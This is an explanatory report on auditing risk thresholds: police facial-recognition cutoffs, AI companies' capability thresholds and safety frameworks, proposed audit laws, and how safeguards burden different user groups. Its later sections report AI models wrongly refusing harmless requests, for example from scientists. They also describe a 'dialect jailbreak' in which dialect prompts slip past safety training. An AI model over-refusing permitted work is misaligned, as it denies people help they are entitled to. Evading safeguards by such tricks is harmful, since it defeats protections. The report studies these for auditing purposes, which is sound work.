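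The delay mattered because the reversal had happened a year before. If the regulator had known about it at the time, it could have asked, while forces still remembered the cases, for evidence that the higher cutoff was losing true matches. The measures against the bias that the Home Office and the council had described to the ICO by August 2026 do not change the cutoff. They are staff training, oversight reporting, equality assessments and plans to replace the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

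### A different algorithm, a different cutoff

The conflict between finding suspects and avoiding bias depends partly on the age of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released the police version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since. The company says the newer versions are more accurate and much less biased. Police leaders were choosing between two settings of the old version, and a newer one might have made that choice much easier.

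The laboratory had already tested one alternative, NEC's NeoFace, with the same group of volunteers. The Metropolitan Police uses NeoFace for live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes the force as saying that the laboratory found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the match thresholds the force uses. Those thresholds were at least 0.6 at first, and 0.64 from July 2024.

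A setting that works for one algorithm can't simply be copied to another, because each has its own scale of scores. Essex Police promised to use "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but that figure came from the NEC test and the force was using Corsight's software. Copying a setting this way could produce many false matches. Even at 0.70, Cognitec's software returned a stranger in more than half of the searches for absent Black subjects.

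The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the Idemia algorithm found every correct image and returned no false matches at any cutoff between 3052 and 3981. Results within that range were therefore the same for every group, and the police would not have to accept more false matches to reduce missed ones.

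A Home Office spokesperson said the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", but that is true only at suitable settings. At a much lower cutoff of 2010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At a cutoff of 7727, the software found 97.4% of Asian subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. With poorer photographs as well, the range of safe cutoffs may be narrower, or there may be none. If forces again ask for more leads, the police could lower the new cutoff until the differences return.

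### The position in late 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement to be in operation during 2026, but by November 2026 it planned to make the system available to police in 2027. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government also plans a new law and an independent body with the power to pause the use of facial recognition. Police would have to show through independent tests that their technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race.

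Such a rule would need to cover the cutoff as well as the software, because Cognitec's algorithm could pass a test for false matches at 0.90 and fail it at 0.80. HMICFRS has made 16 recommendations, including a national facial recognition system by December 2027 with mandatory training. The police still use the Cognitec algorithm, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch says they are running it "at biased settings".

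## Auditing how a threshold was chosen

Much of what outsiders know about the police chiefs' reversal comes from the chiefs' own documents. An AI company that sets a capability threshold also produces drafts, test plans and meeting notes, but outsiders rarely see them. An auditor has to start with these records to judge the choice of threshold. Checking whether the company obeyed its threshold is easier but reveals less, because a company can fully comply with a badly chosen threshold.

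### Fixing the line before the results arrive

The auditor should first find out whether the company set its thresholds before it saw any scores. A company that sees the scores first can choose whichever threshold gives the verdict it wants, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below the threshold. If the company names the deciding test in advance, it has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If it picks the test after seeing the results, the probability that at least one result is favourable is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

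To check whether a company set its pass marks before seeing any scores, the auditor needs the test plan with its pass marks, proof of the plan's date and a log of when each evaluation first ran. The company could prove the date by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that hides the contents but would no longer match if anybody changed a word. The log has to include unfinished versions of the model. Companies often test a model during training, so staff may have seen the first scores months before setting a pass mark, even if they set it a week before the final test.

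### From a harm to a pass mark

Next, the auditor looks for a memo that argues step by step from a harm to a test score. The memo should describe the attacker, explain where such attackers fail today, identify the ability that would get them past that obstacle, and say why a given score shows that a model has it. Where the company has relied on an estimate because it has no evidence for a step, the memo should name the person who made the estimate.

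The last step is often the weakest. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on virology questions, it used the average expert score as the pass mark. An auditor would ask why a model that answers such questions as well as an expert would make a novice dangerous. The 2025 laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that it would. Anthropic may have a good answer, perhaps that it meant the mark as an early warning, but the auditor needs to see that answer in a document written before the test.

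A law could supply the first step by setting the level of severity. The July 2026 text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company under such a law would still have to choose a probability, because one reader might take "foreseeable and material" to mean one in ten and another might take it to mean one in ten thousand.

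### Whether two assessors would agree

The auditor can give two teams the same evidence, without the company's conclusion, and ask each for a verdict. One model is too small a sample, so the teams would need anonymised files on perhaps 20 past models from several companies. Each file should contain the raw scores, the transcripts and the experts' reports, including opinions they wrote before conferring.

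Simple agreement can be misleading because most models are nowhere near the line. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p with the agreement e that chance alone would produce:

**κ = (p − e)/(1 − e)**

Suppose each team decides that 3 of the 20 models crossed the threshold, and the teams agree on 16 verdicts, or 80%. If they had assigned their positive verdicts at random, they would have agreed on average 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.22, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Five models crossed the threshold according to at least one team, but the teams agree on only one of them. The verdict then depends mostly on which team makes it, so the company should define words such as "significant" more precisely before it tests another model.

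### How easily the verdict changes

An auditor can also change one assumption at a time and check whether the result changes. On the virology questions, Mythos 5 would still have passed if Anthropic had doubled the mark. On the planning task, where it fell just short, lowering the mark from 0.80 to 0.75 would have reversed the result, so a company that relied on that task alone would have reached a different verdict depending on which of the two marks it chose.

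The number of attempts a model gets at each task can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the company set the threshold at half of the tasks. The expected share of tasks it solves within k attempts is 1 − 0.8^k, which is 49% after three attempts and 59% after four. The company will therefore probably judge the model safe if it stops at three attempts and dangerous if it allows a fourth, and real attackers can make far more attempts than that.

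For this step, the auditor needs the results of every run, the number of attempts, and a record of the tools and working time testers used to get the model's best performance. The auditor also needs the human comparison group's results to repeat the calculation with an older or newer baseline. A fragile verdict may still be correct, but the company should describe it as borderline.

### Who could overrule it

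At OpenAI, leaders can reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group. Someone in every company has to make the final decision, so an auditor learns little from the fact that they have this power. The auditor would want to know how often leaders have used it, and whether they were more or less cautious than the group advised. That requires the recommendation, the final decision, the signatures and any written objections for every model, including those the company never released.

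Even a complete record can be ambiguous. If leaders accepted all ten of their advisers' recommendations, they may respect the advisers, or the advisers may have learned not to recommend anything the leaders would refuse. Confidential interviews would help auditors determine which explanation is right. Checking how the people who signed are paid would also help, since a bonus that depends on the release date gives them a reason to find the model safe.

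### Whether the line moved

Finally, the auditor puts every version of the threshold on a timeline with the company's internal test results, and applies the old and new wording to the same model. If the two wordings lead to different verdicts, the auditor needs to know which of those results the drafters had seen before they made the change.

This test clearly applies to Anthropic's revision of its CB-2 threshold shortly before the Mythos 5 verdict. An auditor inside the company could ask the same experts to judge the model by the February wording. The auditor could also check whether the drafters of the May wording wrote their first draft before they saw any results from Mythos 5. If they did, most of the suspicion would disappear.

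### What STREAM asks companies to report

Companies could publish much of this evidence in their system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and compare it with the reporting rules for clinical trials. Its checklist covers the threat behind a test, how the test is built and graded, how testers ran the model, the model's results, the human baseline and how the results are interpreted.

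The checklist includes the question of which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. For example, a company might score a test of laboratory troubleshooting from 0 to 100 and announce that a score below 30 rules the ability out and a score above 70 rules it in. If the model then scores 50, the result neither rules the ability in nor rules it out, and the company can't present it as an all-clear.

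The two ranges need separate justifications, because a test may be good at ruling out danger but bad at confirming it. Suppose 95% of dangerous models score above the mark on a knowledge test, but so do 60% of harmless ones, and the company initially thinks its model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A score below the mark cuts the probability of danger from 50% to 11%, while a score above it raises the probability only to 61%.

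STREAM asks companies to state what would prove their report's conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. As the checklist is worded, a company that admits to setting them afterwards has still answered the question. The admission is useful even if the rule looks lenient, because it lets readers discount the conclusion, which they wouldn't know to do if the report didn't mention timing.

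Other checklist items help with the remaining steps. A report should state how far human graders agreed, how many times the company ran each test, how the results changed under other conditions, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. It should also state how long the company had to interpret the results before release, since two days would leave little time for an objection. The checklist doesn't cover who could overrule the verdict or whether the company had recently changed its threshold.

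OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows why such rules matter. Its text leaves out pass marks, so readers couldn't tell how close the result was. STREAM doesn't yet cover cyber tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend. They also describe how OpenAI rewrote a published multiple-choice test with open-ended questions when testing its earlier o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody can compare the two sets of scores without a full account of the change.

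STREAM grades the reporting only. A company could answer every item honestly about a test that measures the wrong ability.

### Grades for published frameworks

Another kind of assessment examines the companies' safety frameworks, the policies that contain their thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with quotations and reasons.

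Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

| Dimension | Median company | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The 54% matches the plain average of the four figures in the last column, 53.75%, which suggests that the four dimensions are weighted equally. A reader who cares mainly about thresholds might give half the weight to risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers them, and divide the rest equally among the other three. The imaginary company would then score about 49%. Different weights could also change the order of the real companies, so the sensitivity check applies to the graders' weights as well.

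Companies scored poorly on quantitative thresholds across the industry, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues note that this may leave a company unable to show that its thresholds and safeguards are set at the right level. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', so they could all relax their standards together without breaking their promises.

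The grading also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell this from a sensible update. It was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

In its November 2025 indicators, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also compared how companies set and apply their risk tolerance, using the EU's Code of Practice as the standard. Under the code, companies should set clear and measurable thresholds, explain why these ensure safety, and include a safety margin. The institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they defined their thresholds, and that Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis"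 without giving details. It assessed eight companies whether or not they had a framework, and found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published none, a failing that a grading of published frameworks would miss.

The Future of Life Institute's account of xAI shows why a threshold should not be judged only by whether it can be measured. Besides its limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, xAI set a rule that a model must lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The rule is easy to check, but a model that lied 49% of the time would satisfy it. The institute objects that xAI did not tie its numbers to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. An auditor who checked only whether a threshold was measurable would prefer xAI's to Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's describes a danger.

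Both assessments can go out of date quickly. The institute used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and Anthropic has since rewritten both of its weapons thresholds.

### Promises on paper

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. One example is the sixfold safety buffer that Anthropic promised and later abandoned. A grader who read the policy in 2023 would reasonably have given credit for the buffer, but could not have learned from the policy that some of the tests were inadequate for maintaining it.

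A grade can also be too low. A company that keeps careful records, listens to dissent and tests its models for weeks will get a low grade if it mentions none of this in public. A lawyer may even advise it to promise as little as possible, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Some companies may respond to this risk by writing vaguer promises, even though detailed ones earn better grades.

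### Who may audit

Several governments and legislators want outsiders to examine more than the published policies. Their plans differ in who sets the threshold and how much of that choice an auditor may question.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the threshold | Does the audit cover that choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audits | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | No, only compliance |
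| California auditor registry | Signed law | Developer | No, only compliance with state law |
| California verification organisations | Signed law | Developer | Possibly, as part of assessing safety and risk |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Unclear |
| Federal draft bill of June 2026 | Discussion draft | Developer | Yes, as part of judging the framework's adequacy |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | No, evaluators test models against the standards |
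| Federal hazard levels | Anonymous proposal | Federal agencies | No, examiners check the safeguards |

In *United States*, the lawyer Tam describes the Illinois duty as an annual independent compliance audit. Such an auditor could discover that a company skipped a test its framework required, or released a model without a promised safeguard. But a compliance audit is only as strict as the framework, and an auditor can hardly find that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". To audit the choice of threshold, the auditor would also need the power to ask why the company chose it and how it would justify the pass mark.

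California has two separate routes to an audit. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), AB 1405 creates a registry for auditors who check compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that can assess models for safety and risk. A verifier judging a model's safety will almost certainly have to consider whether its threshold is set at the right level. In November the governor's advisers went further and recommended that the state set baseline standards itself.

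The federal draft of June 2026 dealt most directly with the choice of threshold. Roll Call (2026) reported that licensed verifiers would check compliance twice a year and assess the adequacy of the developer's framework. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office lists risk thresholds and assessment procedures among what a framework must cover, so a verifier could have concluded that a company followed its threshold but that the threshold was too high.

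By December Congress had three newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

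Embedded evaluators would be in the best position to establish whether a company set a threshold before it had the results, because they could be there when the company made the decision. An annual auditor may arrive eleven months later and have to reconstruct the order of events from logs. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, however, would take effect only after 18 months.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the standards institute NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on federal hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. The proposal circulated in November without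 a named author, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects.

The proposal would have the agencies choose the thresholds, which would stop two companies from setting different ones for equally able models. But it does not specify who would audit the agencies. It does require them to test the thresholds against real incidents and publish them within six months. Incidents can help with cyberattacks, which are common, but much less with biological weapons, where a threshold is meant to prompt action before the first incident.

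Six months is also very little time. The proposal is based on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, but there is no way to measure a model's danger as reliably as an inspector can weigh nuclear material. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and predicts that developing the methods and building a body of certified assessors will take years.

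### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. That condition rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator with a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning evaluators and collecting their fees from the industry. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would at least have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies.

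Independence is more urgent because the White House accord has already created a market for auditors. The voluntary accord provides for both internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external auditors by December 31. Companies choosing an auditor within weeks will probably favour firms they already know.

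Government examiners don't depend on the companies for fees, and they can see classified evidence. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is reasonable for biological and cyber threats, where the reasoning behind a threshold may describe an attack in detail. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the government to set the standards as well, and independent audits to be mandatory.

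Even when the government is in charge, people outside it may be unable to examine how a threshold was chosen. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the administration had shared broad outlines of the framework with a few technology companies, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it.

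Some secrecy is justified. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave dangerous details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The same arrangement would work for a threshold set by a government. An attacker could use the test questions or a description of the steps at which attacks fail, but would learn very little from the pass mark, when it was set, how many times it has changed or how many advisers objected. Most of the audit depends on those four facts.

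## Auditing whom a threshold affects

A company can choose its threshold carefully and still block harmless people in one profession far more often than everyone else. An auditor won't find this in the records of how the company chose the threshold, so they have to send requests through the safeguard, count its mistakes separately for each group of users, and work out how much those mistakes harm each group.

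### Naming the groups first

The auditor should decide which groups to compare before seeing any results. If a safeguard treats eight groups alike and the auditor runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one test falsely shows a difference is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. An auditor who chooses the groups after seeing the results can often find a difference that isn't real, and a company that chooses them this way can leave out the group that fared worst.

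An auditor can identify some of the affected groups from the threshold's subject, such as virologists, doctors and students for a biology threshold, and others from how people get access to the model. When Anthropic improved Fable 5's biology classifier, customers of the cloud services had to wait for it, so an auditor who tested only Anthropic's own app would have overlooked them. An auditor should also consider groups defined by country, language, type of employer or verification status if the safeguard could plausibly treat them differently.

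The auditor then collects harmless and harmful requests typical of each group. Exam questions are easy to obtain and were useful in the 120-question probe of Fable 5, but they differ from what a virologist asks at work. Professionals could supply questions they have recently asked, or the company could sample requests from its logs. Experts should label each request as harmless or harmful without knowing which ones the safeguard blocked.

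### How many requests the test needs

Wrong blocks are usually rare, so a small test will miss all but the largest differences between groups. If the true rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of harmless requests needed from each group is about

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.039/0.0004, or 765 requests per group. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 requests per group, and distinguishing 1% from 10% takes about 100.

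With 15 requests per group, as in the Fable 5 probe, an auditor facing true block rates of 1% and 3% would more often than not see no blocks in either group. The probe found differences with so few requests because those differences were very large. An auditor who makes eight comparisons and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% needs a stricter test for each, which raises the required sample from 765 to about 1,250 requests per group.

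Auditors need a separate sample of harmful requests to measure how often a safeguard misses them. To tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%, they need about 430 harmful requests per group, and few people are qualified to write realistic ones. Sending the same request many times is a poor substitute, because the repeats add no information if the safeguard always gives the same verdict on that request.

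### Why one error rate is not enough

A safeguard that never blocks anything has a false positive rate of zero, so this rate means little unless the auditor also reports how many harmful requests get through.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with 542 biology prompts written by 15 experts. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144. The 144 are not harmless versions of particular prompts among the 398. Many of them are deliberately close to what a model should refuse, such as general questions about virology or biological weapons.

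*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, by Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), measures both errors for 21 open-weight models across many subjects. The table includes some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains prompts that look riskier than they are and some that are harmful.

| Source | Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 3.6% |
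| Marshall and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | About 2% or less | 94.4% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

An auditor who looked only at refusals of harmless requests would rate DeepSeek-V3.1 far above Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the dangerous biology prompts. Airavata refused many harmless requests and also answered many dangerous ones, so its refusals did little to make it safer.

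Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.03). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so they can't rule out a moderate trade-off. Biology does seem to have one at the strict end, since the models that refused the largest shares of dangerous prompts also refused the largest shares of harmless ones. But this trade-off isn't fixed. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same weeks, the share of dangerous prompts that GPT-5.5 refused fell by 15 points. Audits of hosted models therefore need to be dated and repeated.

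Whether a safeguard should refuse a request can also depend on who sends it. Of the 398 prompts that should be refused for the general public, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss. A safeguard that refused all 398 and answered the other 144 would get a perfect score for the general public. For verified scientists, it would wrongly refuse 149 of the 293 prompts it should answer, or 51%. An auditor would therefore have to calculate the rate of wrongful refusals separately for each kind of user.

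### Changing one thing at a time

Biologists and programmers ask different questions, so a gap between their block rates may come from the questions, the people or both. An auditor can separate these causes with a matched-prompt experiment, changing only the dialect, language or stated identity of the user in a request and comparing the verdicts.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests, each in two dialects, and for 40 of them the safeguard blocks one version but not the other. Only these 40 matter for comparing the dialects. If dialect made no difference, each dialect should account for about 20 of the 40 blocks. A split of 30 to 10 or worse, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

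*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) used this design to test two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which were asked to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some versions the user stated an identity, for example "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control version used standard English and stated no identity. Only Gemma 3 ever refused.

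| How the request was written | Soft refusals by Gemma 3 | Share of about 2,200 responses |
|---|---|---|
| User states that he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| African American Vernacular English | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías call the lower refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. The data fit this description for Singlish, but the model refused African American Vernacular English slightly more often than the control. By a rough calculation that ignores the matching, that difference could be due to chance. The refusal rate for African American Vernacular English is much lower only when compared with prompts in which the user stated an identity. Those prompts also gave the user's sex and job, so the comparison changes more than one thing.

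The cleanest result comes from prompts that differed in a single word. After adjusting for each prompt's difficulty, Haq and Saldías estimate that a user who said he was Black was 7.5 percentage points more likely to get a refusal than one who said he was White, while a user who said he was Singaporean was 1.8 points less likely.

It is less clear that safety training caused the gap. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright policy blocks, and users whose stated race was White received 15 of them, more than any other group. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and some of these may have been confusion about an unfinished sentence. Auditors should still count evasions, because they leave the user without an answer, but should count them separately from policy blocks.

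An auditor should also read the answers a model gives, because fewer refusals aren't always a benefit. The answers to Singlish prompts were somewhat more negative in tone than those to standard English. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but native speakers might have phrased them differently.

Other studies vary the group that a request targets. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hateful requests and inserted each of 41 groups, for a total of 32,800 prompts. They sent these to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All the prompts were harmful, so every full answer was a missed refusal. Averaged over the models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish, and least common when it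 was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. The models also refused less often when the targets were men or women than when they were transgender people, although the gender differences weren't significant for GPT-4o.

Extra protection for a group can lead a model to refuse its members more often. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. By contrast, Airavata produced harmful text for 9% of the hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities.

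These studies measured refusals, which come from a model's training and filters, and none of them tested a capability threshold. They mostly covered subjects that have little to do with weapons or hacking. An auditor could adapt the method by sending the same virology question twice, posing first as a student in Lagos and then as a professor in Boston.

Such a test would miss the largest burden in the biology case even if its result were perfect. A classifier that blocks every question about viruses treats a biologist and a historian alike when they ask the same question, but the biologist asks such questions every day and the historian may never ask one. The auditor therefore needs matched prompts to detect different treatment, and each group's typical requests to measure how often its members are blocked.

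### Several cutoffs and several costs

Testing at one cutoff gives only one pair of error rates for each group, and a slightly different cutoff might be much fairer. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police facial recognition, the differences between ethnic groups were large at one setting and absent at a stricter one. If an AI company saved the classifier's score for every test request, an auditor could calculate both error rates for each group at any cutoff without running the test again.

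The auditor also has to know which part of the system refused. Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with its adjustable safety filters off, and again with them set to block only content that was very likely unsafe. The mix of refusals and answers barely changed, presumably because the model's own training caused most of the refusals. In such a system, changing the filter's cutoff would hardly help the people whom the system wrongly refuses.

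The auditor then has to work out what users lose because of the errors. Suppose each scientist has three questions wrongly blocked a month. At a drug company, a colleague with special access can rerun the blocked questions, so a scientist there loses only half an hour a month. A lone researcher who has to find the answers elsewhere loses six hours.

Verification and delay add to this burden. If applying for an exemption takes ten hours of paperwork, a laboratory with 50 scientists spends 12 minutes per person, while the lone researcher spends all ten hours. If approval takes a month, she loses another six hours to wrong blocks while she waits. An error rate doesn't measure this lost time, so the auditor has to ask users how long each block delayed them and what they did next.

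### Three questions from discrimination law

If an auditor finds an unequal burden, the company may reply that the burden is necessary. US disparate-impact law, which judges neutral rules by their effects, has a procedure for such disputes. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (2026) describes how it works in an employment case. The person suing must show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

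An auditor can ask whether a safeguard affects groups unequally, whether it is justified, and whether a less burdensome alternative would work equally well.

In the invented biology example, the safeguard blocked 40% of 20,000 harmless biology requests and 0.5% of the others, so its effect is unequal. To justify this difference, the company would need evidence that the model could give an attacker real help and that the classifier stops most such help. Suppose the company has that evidence, attackers also send 200 harmful biology requests, and the classifier misses four (2%).

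Now suppose another classifier would block only 10% of the harmless biology requests. If it misses four harmful requests, as the first does, the company has no good reason to keep the first. If it misses six, the first classifier catches two more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 6,000 more harmless ones, so it is worth keeping only if a missed harm is more than 3,000 times as bad as a wrong block. A company that keeps it should have to state that judgment openly.

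Outsiders with enough accounts and requests can often answer the first question. The other two usually require evidence that only the company has, such as the miss rates of Fable 5's biology classifier before and after the August change.

The doctrine itself has lost most of its federal support. In April 2025, as Bains recounts in *When Machines Discriminate*, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as possible. Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only* (2026) lists what followed:

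- In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same in July 2026.
- In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, because they imposed liability for unequal effects without regard to intent.

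On October 28 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its guidance on criminal records. But the doctrine remains part of Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

The Justice Department objects that the disparate impact doctrine may lead employers to consider race in their decisions to avoid unequal results, according to Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). Bains replies that the doctrine instead encourages AI developers to test for discriminatory results and correct them. Either way, the objection hardly applies to an audit that compares biologists with programmers, since such an audit doesn't sort anyone by race.

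Discrimination law would not protect biologists and security engineers in any case, because it covers characteristics such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. The three questions are useful here only as a method. An auditor who tested only legally protected groups would overlook the professions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards burden most.

### Testing whether an exemption works

If a company answers the third question by pointing to its trusted access programme, the auditor should check how many legitimate users the programme reaches.

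Suppose a safeguard regularly blocks 100 legitimate scientists. Sixty belong to organisations that may apply for an exemption, and 30 of them complete an application. The company approves 24, of whom 18 get permission from their own institution to use the service. The company could truthfully report an approval rate of 80%, although the exemption helps only 18% of the scientists who need it.

Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied the last of these steps in *After the Award*. She examined the public terms, as of September 19, 2026, of ten programmes that offer researchers AI models or computing power. Two separate AI-assisted reviews coded each programme. She had expected many hidden requirements for institutions, but both reviews found only three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply.

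The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six programmes didn't specify how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what they achieved. In eight or nine, depending on the review, the terms didn't make clear that researchers could use the award as intended without further action by their institution. That count includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles, and the two reviews often differed on this item, so it is better evidence that the programmes were poorly documented than that researchers were blocked.

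Lavinda also followed one award at a US university. She had received a workspace with 25 seats, but the university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. The system automatically created a ticket, but 18 days later she had no substantive answer. Meanwhile, the AI company could count the seats as awarded, although the group could not yet use them as planned. This single case, reported by the person affected, doesn't show how common such delays are.

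Most of the ten programmes give out credits, seats or computing time and do not relax any safeguards. Only one, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, is a verification route, so the study tests exemptions only indirectly. The study reports that access under this programme lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. Scientists must therefore repeat verification to keep their access, and must do so more often if their work is high-risk.

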